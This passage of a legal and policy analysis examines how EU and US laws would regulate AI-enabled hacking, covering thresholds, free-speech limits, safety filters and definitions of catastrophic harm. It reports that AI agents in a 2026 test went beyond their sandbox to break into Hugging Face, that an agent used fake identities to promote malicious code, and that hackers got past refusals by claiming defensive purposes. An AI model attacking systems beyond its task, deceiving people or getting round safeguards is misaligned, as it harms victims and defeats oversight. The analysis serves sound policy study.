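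Another gap in the EU act is that it excludes research, testing and development before a system goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Most of the 2026 break-ins that nobody ordered happened during training or testing. Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, a Brennan Center for Justice analysis, that safeguards must also address risky uses of advanced models out of public view.

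A forward-looking rule could affect the whole attack, including the part no person sees. If the law covers the underlying model, the developer must consider the risk of hacking in advance and explain how it will reduce that risk. Refusal training, account monitoring or limits on access could each stop the agent before it sent the e-mail.

However, the US frontier laws would not cover many attacks of this kind. The theft of one company's records would normally fall far below the usual thresholds for catastrophic risk, which are more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The criminal might also use a smaller model that the law does not cover. And a successful break-in does not by itself prove that a developer broke a law requiring it to publish and follow a safety plan. Ordinary laws against fraud and computer intrusion fit such a theft better.

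In AISI's July tests, an agent used fake identities to promote malicious code. Honest labels on its messages could have warned the software project's maintainer. But they would not have stopped the agent from trying the same thing elsewhere, and a maintainer who judged the code on its merits would still have had to spot the danger.

### Free-speech limits in the United States

The First Amendment makes content-focused rules harder to defend in American courts. If a law restricts speech because of its message, the government generally must show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. Fraud is a long-standing exception, so the criminal in the example has no right to send the deceptive e-mail. Political deepfakes are much harder to regulate because they can be satire.

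The maker of a parody video of Kamala Harris challenged California's law on deceptive election deepfakes in *Kohls v. Bonta*. A federal judge blocked most of the law in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025. He accepted that deepfakes pose real risks but found that the law restricted too much protected speech. The law allowed parody with a label, but the required label would have filled the screen of many videos.

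Laws that require only a mark of origin are more likely to survive in court. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to require factual, uncontroversial information in advertisements if the burden is reasonable. Lawyers disagree about how far this principle extends beyond advertising. A hidden mark at least avoids the problem with California's election label, which drowned out a video's message.

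Most rules on model development regulate conduct, such as securing a server or testing a model before release. The First Amendment is a weaker obstacle to these rules than to rules about content, even if they indirectly affect what a company publishes. Duties to write and publish risk assessments are more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked a California requirement that online companies report on how their services might expose children to harmful material. The court found that the requirement probably forced companies to give opinions about speech.

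An AI developer could use that decision to challenge a compulsory report on catastrophic risk. The state could reply, with good reason, that whether a model can break into a computer is a technical fact that people can test, whereas the harm that a lawful article does to a child is a matter of opinion. This reply would be weaker for broad forecasts about society than for the results of a hacking test.

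Restrictions on published code raise the hardest free-speech questions. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), an appeals panel held that an encryption program's source code was protected speech and that the government could not require a licence to publish it. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules and the rehearing never took place. Another appeals court took a similar view of source code in *Junger v. Daley* (2000).

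In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the court agreed that code can be speech but upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the ban was aimed at what the program did. The same reasoning would help a government restrict a model because it could carry out cyberattacks.

None of these decisions settles the status of model weights. People can learn how a program works by reading its source code, but they can't learn how a model works by reading billions of numbers, so weights seem more like a machine than a statement. But researchers also publish weights so that others can study and improve them, much as they share other scientific work. A ban on publishing weights would therefore face a more serious challenge than a requirement to test a model or secure its servers.

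The First Amendment restrains governments, not private companies, so a developer can make its models refuse hacking questions. A law requiring the same refusals would be more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge, especially if it covered information found in any security textbook.

### Filters that block hacking requests

Developers use filters to stop people from using their models for hacking. A typical filter is a separate AI model that reads the request or the reply and blocks it if it looks dangerous. Developers can also send risky questions to a weaker model, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5, according to CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*. These safeguards combine the two approaches because they judge individual requests and replies, as a content rule would, but are meant to keep users from exploiting an ability. The ability remains in the model, and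 anyone who can turn off the filter can use it.

Attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. A defender may have to write working attack code to confirm that a flaw is real and that a repair has fixed it. An investigator has to read the commands an intruder ran. A filter that checks only the code or commands has little evidence of the user's purpose.

Hugging Face ran into this problem while investigating the July attack. Its staff wanted AI models to analyse the log of the agents' actions, which contained real attack commands and malicious code. They first sent the material to leading commercial models, whose filters blocked the requests. Mint's *OpenAI couldn't stop its own rogue AI. A Chinese model did* names Fable 5 as one of the models they tried.

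The staff turned to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI. Its weights are public, so Hugging Face could run it on its own computers. Hugging Face says its AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model in-house also kept the attackers' data and stolen credentials from leaving the company. Hugging Face did not say how much time it lost to the refusals.

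The agents that attacked Hugging Face faced no such filters, because OpenAI had switched them off to test its own models. Hugging Face had initially suspected that the attacker either bypassed a commercial model's safeguards or used an open model without any. The incident is good evidence that filters can obstruct defenders, but it provides little evidence of how well they stop outside criminals.

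One argument for filters is that attackers are hard to tell apart from defenders. In other recent attacks, according to CNA, hackers tricked models into helping by claiming to do legitimate defensive work. If a developer accepted such claims without checking them, the filter would stop only attackers who were careless or who admitted their purpose.

Even an accurate filter can block far more defenders than attackers, because defenders usually outnumber attackers. Suppose that 10,000 security requests include 100 from attackers. A filter that stops 95% of the attackers' requests and wrongly blocks 10% of the others would block 95 malicious requests and 990 legitimate ones. These figures are invented, but the pattern holds wherever attackers are a small minority. The filter could still be worthwhile if one successful attack would do far more damage than hundreds of delays. It would be much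 harder to accept if it delayed defenders during an attack.

Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and visiting researcher at King's College London, told CNA that restrictions on legitimate defenders put them at a disadvantage, since attackers can still get capable models elsewhere. He expects that disadvantage to grow as open models improve. But filters on commercial models can keep attackers from using the strongest systems, as long as those systems remain ahead of the open ones. That gives defenders some time to find and repair flaws, provided they can use the stronger models themselves.

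Verified access is the main proposed remedy. A developer checks who a security team is and what it does, then lets the team use hacking abilities that remain blocked for everyone else. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, after the attack. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment firm Robert W. Baird, told CNA that developers should move toward verified access instead of removing their safeguards.

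Hugging Face's incident report describes the refusals as a gap to plan for, not as an argument against safety measures on commercial models. But the company's co-founder Clément Delangue wrote on X that all defenders, "not just a few selected ones", need more powerful models without restrictions.

Delangue has identified a real weakness of verified access. Large companies can prove that they employ security specialists, but a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains open-source software may find this much harder. Private developers would also decide who counts as a defender, including in countries whose governments distrust one another. And verified accounts are valuable to thieves, as suggested by the reported misuse of a contractor's credentials to reach Anthropic's Mythos model.

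Verification also has to happen before an emergency. The agents spread through Hugging Face's network within hours, which left little time to apply for access and wait for approval. Hugging Face advises other organisations to vet in advance a capable model that they can run themselves. That would protect them from refusals, but it requires suitable computers and staff, and the best model they can run may be weaker than the attacker's.

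Regulators could also measure how often filters block legitimate users. China's 2024 standard did this for ordinary content by capping refusals of acceptable questions at 5%. A similar test for cybersecurity would need realistic requests from defenders, including attack logs like those Hugging Face submitted. Developers would have to keep some of the test material secret so that attackers could not copy the requests that got through.

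## Which developers and models a law covers

A forward-looking rule applies to developers whose models have not yet hurt anyone, so legislators cannot use past harm to decide whom it covers. Existing laws and proposals use four kinds of threshold: the amount of computation used in training, the cost of that computation, the size of the company, and the model's measured hacking ability. A good threshold lets a developer know in advance whether the law applies, is hard to avoid, and separates dangerous models from the rest. Thresholds based on computation, cost, or company size are easy to check in advance but only roughly track danger. Tests of hacking ability track the danger from hacking better, but a developer cannot know the result before training the model.

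| Law or proposal | Threshold for the model | Threshold for the company |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (extra safety duties) | More than 10^25 operations, or designation by the European Commission | None |
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations | For the main duties, more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | More than 10^26 operations | "Large": more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months. "Very large": more than $5 billion and at least $10 billion |
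| AI Kill Switch Act (July 2026 text) | Computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices | At least $500 million in gross revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year |
| Executive Order 14409 | A classified level of hacking ability | None; participation is voluntary |

In the three states, a company that passes the compute threshold but not the revenue threshold still has some duties. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires such a company to publish basic information about each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents. Only a company above both thresholds must publish a safety framework. American Legal Blogger describes a similar division in Illinois. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* exempts the state's accredited universities when they do academic research on AI.

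### Training compute

An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication. The American threshold of 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) is ten times the EU's threshold of 10^25.

EU law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities", which bring extra safety duties, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. A developer can contest this presumption with evidence about what the model can do, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having these capabilities. California's law provides for neither developer challenges nor designations below its threshold.

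A much lower EU threshold, 10^23, helps determine whether a model counts as general-purpose. The European Commission's *General FAQ* equates it with the computation typically used to train a model with one billion parameters. Models between the two EU thresholds have lighter duties, such as publishing a summary of their training material.

Developers can estimate training compute with a standard approximation:

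C ≈ 6ND

C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the model's weights), and D is the number of tokens (the words and word fragments in the training data). Making a prediction for each token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six per parameter for each token.

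PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* gives an example from the Commission, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. Multiplying these figures by six gives 7.5 × 10^22, which matches the Commission's total. A model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens would need far more:

C ≈ 6 × 10^12 × (1.7 × 10^13) = 1.02 × 10^26

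This model would be just above the American threshold. But many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and N is then the number used. If the trillion-parameter model used 50 billion per token, the same training would take about 5 × 10^24 operations, half the EU threshold.

Developers can tell well in advance whether they will pass a training-compute threshold, because they choose the model's size and the amount of data before training. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the AI Act's recitals say developers should know beforehand that they will pass its threshold, since training takes considerable planning. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or expecting to, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign Code of Practice*. California's law applies once a company has begun a training run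 that it intends to take past 10^26 operations.

A developer slightly above the threshold can get below it by training on less data. In the example, cutting the training data from 17 trillion to 16.6 trillion tokens, or about 2%, would bring the total down to 9.96 × 10^25 and barely weaken the model. A developer far above the threshold would have to accept a much weaker model. Dividing the training into stages would not avoid the threshold in California, because the law adds fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications to the original run.

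The amount of compute used to train a model is only a rough guide to how dangerous it is. More compute has generally produced more capable models, but researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, AI policy consultant De Mooy (2026) calls compute "a screen, not a definition of risk" and argues that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can change what a model can do without taking it past the threshold. California's rule on later training only partly solves this problem, because a short period of extra training can greatly change a model's abilities while adding almost nothing to its total compute.

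### What training compute leaves out

Training compute does not include the computation a model uses after training, such as when an agent reasons about a problem for longer or tries again after a failure. If an agent has a 5% chance of exploiting a software flaw on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. Real attempts often fail for the same reason, so the true gain would be smaller. But hacking suits repeated attempts, because an attacker can often see immediately whether one has worked.

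Better tools can also make an agent more dangerous without changing its training compute. A model with a terminal and a network scanner can attack systems that the same model could only discuss in a chat window. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that rules built around individual models or systems will probably fail to address risks from using agents in real-world settings.

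Many copies of a model working together can also achieve more than one copy could alone, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face probably did. Running more copies requires more chips but doesn't increase the model's training compute.

Distillation trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, giving it some of the larger model's abilities at much lower cost. Training a 30-billion-parameter distilled model on five trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10^23 operations, less than 1% of California's threshold. New York's original act covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in computing power to train, according to JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*. The amended act has no such clause, and California's law never had one. In the EU, a smaller variant of a general-purpose model still counts as general-purpose, as Technology's Legal Edge notes, but that status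 alone does not bring the extra safety duties.

Publishing a model's weights does not exempt the developer from California's law, but someone who downloads the model and retrains it slightly would probably not count as a frontier developer. The definition requires a person to have used, or to intend to use, enough computation to pass the threshold. Retraining the trillion-parameter model on one billion tokens, perhaps to stop it from refusing hacking requests, would take only about 6 × 10^21 operations, or one 17,000th of the original training.

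In the EU, a company that modifies another company's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. Removing a model's safeguards can take far less compute.

The Kill Switch bill has a different gap for open weights. The U.S. Congress text covers a company only if it makes its technology available through a programmatic interface, a hosted service or a "similar mechanism". A developer that only publishes weights for download could argue that the bill does not apply. Leaving such developers out is practical because they cannot shut down copies on other people's computers, but the public may then have no protection from a dangerous model that nobody can recall.

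### Training cost

The Kill Switch bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at the prevailing US price of cloud computing. The Secretary of Homeland Security would determine that price, so a company with its own data center could not avoid coverage by reporting low internal costs.

A fixed dollar amount buys more computation as prices fall. Suppose a chip costs $2 an hour to rent and performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. $100 million then buys 50 million hours, or about 7 × 10^25 operations. If the price falls to $1, the same money buys about 1.4 × 10^26. A model that took 10^26 operations to train would be above a $100 million threshold at the old price and below it at the new one, even though its abilities would be the same.

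Developers also have a harder time knowing in advance whether a law covers them under a cost threshold than under a compute threshold. They have to predict the government's price for computing power and decide which work to include. The bill refers to computing power used to "develop" a system, which could include failed experiments and testing as well as the final training run. And because cost is a measure of computation, a cost threshold also fails to account for tools, distillation and many copies, just as a compute threshold does.

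### Company size

Revenue is a fair guide to whether a company can afford auditors and security staff, though a poor one to what its models can do. California lawmakers used it mainly to spare small companies. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained in an early analysis that the $100 million revenue threshold was meant to avoid overburdening smaller startups. The committee's later analysis, *SB 53* (2025), records that lawmakers raised the threshold to $500 million in response to opponents' concerns.

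Companies can easily check their revenue for the previous year, and California includes affiliates' revenue in the total, which makes it hard for a company to stay under the threshold by using a small subsidiary. But a company can develop dangerous models before it has many customers. If its revenue grew from $200 million in 2026 to $3 billion in 2027, California would not treat it as a large developer until January 2028. Until then, it could release several frontier models without publishing a safety framework.

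New York's original act was stricter with companies of this kind because it defined a large developer by its total spending on computing power to train frontier models, with a threshold of $100 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* confirms that the amendment replaced this test with California's revenue test. A startup with billions from investors but few sales could have been a large developer under the old definition but not the new one.

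The Kill Switch bill's revenue threshold is narrower than California's because it counts only revenue from the covered technology. A retailer with large sales and a small AI service would fall below it. This revenue may be hard to calculate for companies that sell AI as part of a larger product, such as an office software subscription. The bill also covers companies that operate systems built on a covered model, so a large seller of agents could be covered without training a model itself. It exempts personal, academic and non-commercial use.

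The Kill Switch bill would not cover a developer that kept all its models for internal use. But a company already covered because of a commercial product would probably have to be able to shut down its unreleased models too, since the proposed duty extends to any covered technology "of such covered entity". The treatment of internal models matters because one of the models in the Hugging Face attack was an internal research model.

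The FRONTIER Act sets thresholds for both revenue and spending. The bill's July text counts both over the previous 36 months and updates the totals monthly. Its revenue threshold for a large developer averages less than $17 million a year, low enough that a heavily funded company with modest sales could qualify, though a company with no revenue could not, however much it spent. The agency in charge could raise the thresholds but could not lower them to include a small, dangerous developer.

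The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office explains that each tier of companies would have all the duties of the tiers below it. Every frontier developer would have to publish reports on its models, large developers would also need a safety framework and a yearly audit, and very large developers would also need continuing assessment by a licensed outside body.

A company might have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, spent $2 billion on AI over three years and earned $80 million in that time. It would be a large developer under the FRONTIER Act but would have only the basic duties in California. The Kill Switch bill would not cover it because its revenue is too low.

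These thresholds also miss some outside evaluators, a group that includes Irregular, which supplied the test environments in several of the 2026 break-ins. An evaluator that neither trains frontier models nor earns large sums from them would not be covered, even when it runs some of the most dangerous tests.

### The case for simple thresholds

Simple thresholds let companies know whether a law covers them. A startup that has used 10^24 operations can tell from its own records that California's frontier law does not apply. If the law instead covered any model with "dangerous capabilities", every small developer and university laboratory might have to pay for expert tests to find out whether it had any duties.

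SB 53 is meant to track "the very most advanced" systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. This focus on the companies most likely to reach new and dangerous abilities first is reasonable when a regulator has few staff, but it becomes harder to defend as smaller models improve. The law states that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risks in the future and may require further legislation.

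A compute threshold therefore works best as a first filter for deciding which developers must assess their models. Falling below the threshold is weak evidence that a model is safe.

### A classified test of hacking ability

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), bases coverage on a model's hacking ability. It directs federal agencies to create a classified benchmark of advanced cyber capabilities and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model has reached that level, after consulting other officials.

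In principle, this threshold tracks the danger of hacking better than a compute or revenue threshold does. It could cover a small distilled model with strong hacking skills and leave out a larger model without them. However, benchmark results depend on the tools, time and number of attempts that testers allow. The benchmark also tests only cyber capabilities, so it may miss a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

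Developers cannot know in advance whether the order will cover their model. They can ask the government about a model under development, but under the order the government will share its assessments only "as appropriate". IAPS, an AI policy research organisation, points out that the order does not specify which factors will determine the threshold. On 3 August 2026 the White House announced that it had finished the testing framework. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that the White House did not release the document, the metrics or a starting date. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, adds that the White House would not disclose who had seen the framework.

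On paper, developers can also avoid the order by declining to take part. The Congressional Research Service warns in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) of gaps if major developers refuse or if the criteria are too narrow. In practice, the government can pressure companies. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that a senior NSA official wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the participants. Without those names, it is hard for outsiders to judge how many developers the scheme covers.

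Keeping some of the benchmark secret makes sense, because published test tasks could teach attackers useful methods or let developers train a model to score just below the threshold. Publishing the general criteria carries less of this risk. De Mooy compares the order with US export controls, under which officials have long published limits such as encryption key lengths while keeping their assessment methods classified. She wants the government to publish the categories of ability that lead to designation, the standard of evidence and the process by which the NSA director decides.

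Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* contrasts the US order's classified benchmark with the EU's public criteria. An EU developer can compare its training compute with a published number and then argue that its model is less dangerous than the number suggests. Under the US order, a developer may not know what it would need to disprove. Independent researchers also cannot check whether the threshold is too high, for example whether it would include a model as capable as those that broke into Hugging Face.

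## How laws define catastrophic harm, and whether mass hacking fits

A law's definition of catastrophe determines which dangers a covered developer must assess and plan for. California, New York, Illinois and the pending FRONTIER Act use almost the same definition, which covers only very large harm from a single incident. A hacking campaign could cost billions and still fall outside it, for example if a person supervised the attack or if most of the losses were lost sales.

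### The shared definition in US frontier laws

The text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, defines a catastrophic risk by five elements:

- The risk is foreseeable and material.
- The developer's handling of a frontier model would contribute materially to the harm.
- More than 50 people die or suffer serious injuries, or property losses and damage exceed $1 billion.
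- The harm arises from a single incident.
- In that incident, the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the RAISE Act, contains the same elements. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the Illinois definition "virtually identical" to the other two.

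The definition concerns risk, so it can be met before anyone has died or lost money. The reported damage from the Hugging Face intrusion was far below $1 billion, but the intrusion could still be evidence that similar agents pose a catastrophic risk. Handling a model includes developing and storing it, so the definition also covers unreleased models and stolen weights.

SB 53 sets no minimum probability for a "material" risk. If a model creates a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a $100 billion attack, the expected loss is $100 million a year, but developers might disagree about whether the risk is material or too remote to count. Large developers make this judgment first, because the act requires them to define their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

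The model need not be the only cause of the harm, but the act excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not contribute materially. An agent that chooses victims and breaks into their networks clearly contributes materially, even if it uses an ordinary scanning program. A model that only corrects the spelling in a ransom note probably does not. The act also excludes risks from information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere, and from lawful federal government activity.

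Deaths and serious injuries count together, so 20 deaths and 35 serious injuries would be enough. But the act doesn't combine harm to people with harm to property. An attack that killed 40 people, seriously injured no one else, and destroyed $900 million of property would meet neither threshold.

The last element leaves out a large class of hacking. If a criminal uses a model to plan and carry out a cyberattack but supervises it closely, the attack has human oversight, involves no chemical or nuclear weapon, and does not involve a model evading anyone's control. Read literally, the definition excludes such an attack, however much damage it does. On that reading, it would exclude the Chinese espionage campaign that used Claude, because people directed and oversaw it. That campaign also had no reported damage on the required scale. A state could argue that only oversight meant to prevent harm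 is "meaningful", but SB 53 does not include that limit. It also does not define "cyberattack" or "single incident".

The FRONTIER Act partly closes this gap. The July text tracked by LegiScan also counts help with a "cyber weapon", if that help is not publicly available. Such help would count even if a human attacker supervised the AI. But the bill does not define "cyber weapon", so a developer could argue that the term covers destructive malware but not every tool for breaking into a network.

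### Lower and broader thresholds

The AI Kill Switch Act has a much lower toll, and the EU AI Act has none.

| Law or bill | Toll | Losses that count | How hacking fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois acts | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion | Tangible or intangible property, but not falls in share value | A cyberattack without meaningful human oversight |
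| FRONTIER Act | Same | Same | Also, help with a "cyber weapon" that is not publicly available |
| AI Kill Switch Act | At least 10 deaths or $100 million | "Economic damages" | Unintended conduct that causes the toll, or a loss of control |
| EU AI Act | None | Significant effects on the EU market, health, safety, security, rights or society | A risk specific to the most capable models that can spread at scale |

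The Kill Switch bill in the U.S. Congress includes the toll in its definition of a "covered incident", an event that has already happened and that would let the government order a shutdown. The bill counts deaths but not injuries, and the system's conduct must cause the harm, not merely contribute to it. Sabotage of a shutdown instruction, hiding from a monitoring mechanism and loss of control each qualify even without a toll.

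The bill excludes events during red-teaming or other structured testing. OpenAI could have argued that this exclusion covered the 2026 attack on Hugging Face because it happened during a test. The government could have answered that the test ended once the attack went beyond the sandbox, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment.

The EU's term is "systemic risk", which the definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* limits to risks that are specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and able to spread at scale across the value chain, meaning the businesses that build on or use a model. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or their foreseeable effects on matters such as public security. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that the Code of Practice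 names offensive hacking and loss of control among the risks that need particular attention. Signatories therefore have to consider mass hacking without first estimating whether it would cost more than $1 billion.

The EU definition gives regulators more discretion but developers less certainty. Two experts could agree on every fact about a model but still disagree about whether its effects are "significant". A developer could also argue that a risk is not specific to advanced models if older models can carry out the same attacks.

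### Break-ins at 200,000 small firms

Suppose a criminal tells a group of agents to break into as many small firms as possible and demand ransoms. They get into 200,000 firms, and each loses $6,000:

200,000 × $6,000 = $1.2 billion

The total is above the $1 billion threshold, but no single victim's loss is close to it. The campaign could count as one incident or many, depending on how the agents carried it out. If they used one flaw in a popular accounting program over a single weekend, most people would call it one incident. If several unconnected criminals used the same model over nine months, guessing different passwords each time, it would look like thousands of incidents.

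It is harder to classify a case in which one criminal's agents use many methods over several weeks. The wording of SB 53 supports treating it as one incident, because it ties the incident to what the model does and not to each victim. Under its own terms, the act should also be interpreted liberally to achieve its purposes, and its findings list AI-enabled hacking as a concern. But the word "single" must exclude some cases, because it would have no effect if every crime involving the same model belonged to one incident.

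The next difficulty is what counts as damage to or loss of property. Suppose each firm's $6,000 consists of $1,000 in destroyed data and stolen money, $1,500 in repair costs and $3,500 in lost business.

| Losses that count as property damage | Per firm | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Destroyed data and stolen money | $1,000 | $200 million |
| The same, plus repair costs | $2,500 | $500 million |
| The same, plus lost business | $6,000 | $1.2 billion |

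On these invented but plausible figures, the attack passes the threshold only if lost business counts. Repair costs probably count, since the cost of restoring something is a common measure of the damage to it. Lost business is more doubtful, because a sale a shop never made is not obviously its property. Congress was clearer in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, whose definition of "loss" expressly includes revenue lost because service was interrupted.

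However, SB 53 covers intangible property and specifically excludes the loss of value of equity. That exclusion would be unnecessary if the act covered only damaged objects and files, so the drafters may have expected some purely financial losses to count. A court could instead see the exclusion as a precaution. The Kill Switch bill avoids most of this dispute because "economic damages" is a broader term and even the lowest total in the table is twice the bill's $100 million threshold.

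The Kill Switch bill raises a different problem, because the toll applies to conduct "unintended by a developer or operator". The criminal intended the break-ins, but the model's developer did not. If only one of them has to have not intended the conduct, the attack qualifies. If both have to have not intended it, deliberate mass hacking falls outside this part of the bill, and the government would have to rely on another part, such as concealment from a monitoring mechanism.

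The criminal's role matters under the state laws because they test for human oversight. One person could not meaningfully supervise this campaign in detail, since spending one minute on each victim would take 3,333 hours, or more than a year and a half of full-time work. But a gang that approved each batch of targets and negotiated the ransoms could more plausibly be said to supervise its agents, so its attack would, perversely, be less likely to count as catastrophic harm.

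To prove the model's contribution to such an attack, investigators would need the victims' logs to show what the intruders did and the developer's transcripts to show which model chose the commands. Small firms often keep poor logs, and the developer would have no transcripts if the criminal ran an open-weight model on private servers.

Before an attack, a developer could instead compare teams of hackers with and without the model in a realistic test. If the results imply that the gang could have broken into 50,000 firms without the model, then the model would account for an extra 150,000 break-ins and $900 million in losses. Although that share is below $1 billion, the definition applies the threshold to the total harm, to which the model must contribute materially. Three-quarters of the losses should easily count as a material contribution.

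### NotPetya

The NotPetya attack did not involve a frontier model, but its losses were large, so it is a useful test of whether a similar attack with AI would count as catastrophic harm today. In June 2017, the malware spread from the servers of a Ukrainian software firm to businesses around the world. The White House blamed the Russian military, and its press secretary said the attack had caused "billions of dollars in damage", according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Says Russia to Blame for Last June’s NotPetya Cyber Attack* (2018). The White House estimated the total at $10 billion.

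NotPetya would probably meet the single-incident requirement, because it was one piece of malware that spread from one source. Most of its victims were outside the United States, but that would not matter because SB 53's definition has no geographical limit. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) cites an estimate by the security firm ESET that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine.

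Whether the attack passes the threshold depends on the total loss and how much of it was property damage. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, reported that the shipping company Maersk's $200 million to $300 million loss consisted of lost revenue and cleanup costs. At the drug company Merck, the attack shut down production, and Merck had to borrow vaccines from a US government emergency stockpile. If the total was $10 billion, property damage would have to make up more than 10% of it to pass the threshold. An earlier count by the security company Cybereason, limited to companies that had reported losses, came to $1.2 billion, and property damage would have to make up more than 83% of that total.

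Suppose military hackers used a frontier model to help write a modern NotPetya, then released the malware themselves. California's definition would probably not cover the attack, even if it indisputably caused billions in damage, because the model worked under human supervision and only the malware spread unsupervised. The FRONTIER Act's definition would cover it if the malware counted as a cyber weapon and the model's help was not publicly available. Part of NotPetya used attack code that had leaked online two months earlier, so a developer could argue that help with that part did not count.

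The result would change if the hackers released agents that chose their own targets and found new ways into each network, because the model itself would then be carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful oversight. Both the state laws and the FRONTIER Act would cover that attack if the property losses were high enough. Whether the model acts without meaningful oversight is a poor guide to how much harm it could do, since the same officers could cause the same damage either way.

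### A theft of secrets that destroys nothing

An agent could also do great harm by copying files and leaving the originals intact. Suppose it steals the plans of the systems that protect a country's power grid and sends them to a hostile government. The power stays on and nobody is hurt, but that government now knows how to cause a blackout.

The Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the US president, lists the theft of sensitive strategic information separately from property destruction and business disruption. The US definitions fit this kind of theft badly. Their list of crimes includes theft, and a secret can be intangible property, since the Supreme Court treated trade secrets as property in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). A company's loss of a secret formula worth $2 billion could therefore pass the threshold. But a grid operator does not sell its protection plans, so their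 secrecy is hard to price. A $3 billion fall in the operator's market value would not count toward the threshold, because the definitions exclude losses of equity.

A state could argue that the theft creates a foreseeable risk of a later blackout that would kill more than 50 people. It would have to show that the deaths arose from the theft, even though a foreign government separately decided to attack. The EU definition fits better because it includes effects on public security and does not require a minimum amount of financial damage or number of deaths.

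### The case for a high bar, and two alternatives

A high threshold for catastrophic harm lets a developer with limited safety staff concentrate on a few extreme scenarios instead of every crime a customer might commit. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts SB 53's subject with more immediate problems such as bias, misinformation and privacy, which other laws can address.

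A low threshold would also produce many false alarms. The Council of Economic Advisers estimated that malicious cyber activity cost the US economy between $57 billion and $109 billion in 2016, before AI agents like those of 2026 existed. Ordinary cybercrime would constantly exceed a $1 million threshold, and regulators would struggle to find the serious warnings among the routine ones.

Legislators have also agreed on the high threshold. A commentator quoted in Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* said the approach could become the "bones of a consensus approach" in federal law. The exact numbers look more like a compromise than a measurement of danger. In July 2025 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) described SB 53 as covering risks of more than 100 deaths, twice the final figure. New York's original act also used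 100 deaths, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

The main objection is that serious attacks can fall far below the legal threshold. If agents disabled a region's hospital computers, killing 12 people and costing $300 million, the attack would not meet the state laws' threshold for deaths or damage. This matters less for safety planning, because measures that keep a model from attacking 200,000 firms should also help protect 200. It is a bigger problem where the definition limits government action. The FRONTIER Act would allow emergency orders only for an "imminent catastrophic risk", so an agency could be unable to issue one for a model likely to cause the hospital attack.

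An aggregate-loss test would add up the losses from related attacks, so no one would need to settle whether 200,000 break-ins are one incident. There is precedent in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which lets federal prosecutors combine losses from a related course of conduct over a year. AGORA's text of the *EU AI Act* (2024) also groups related harms, though for a different purpose. It defines a "widespread infringement" partly by whether the same operator is causing harm with common features in at least three member states at once.

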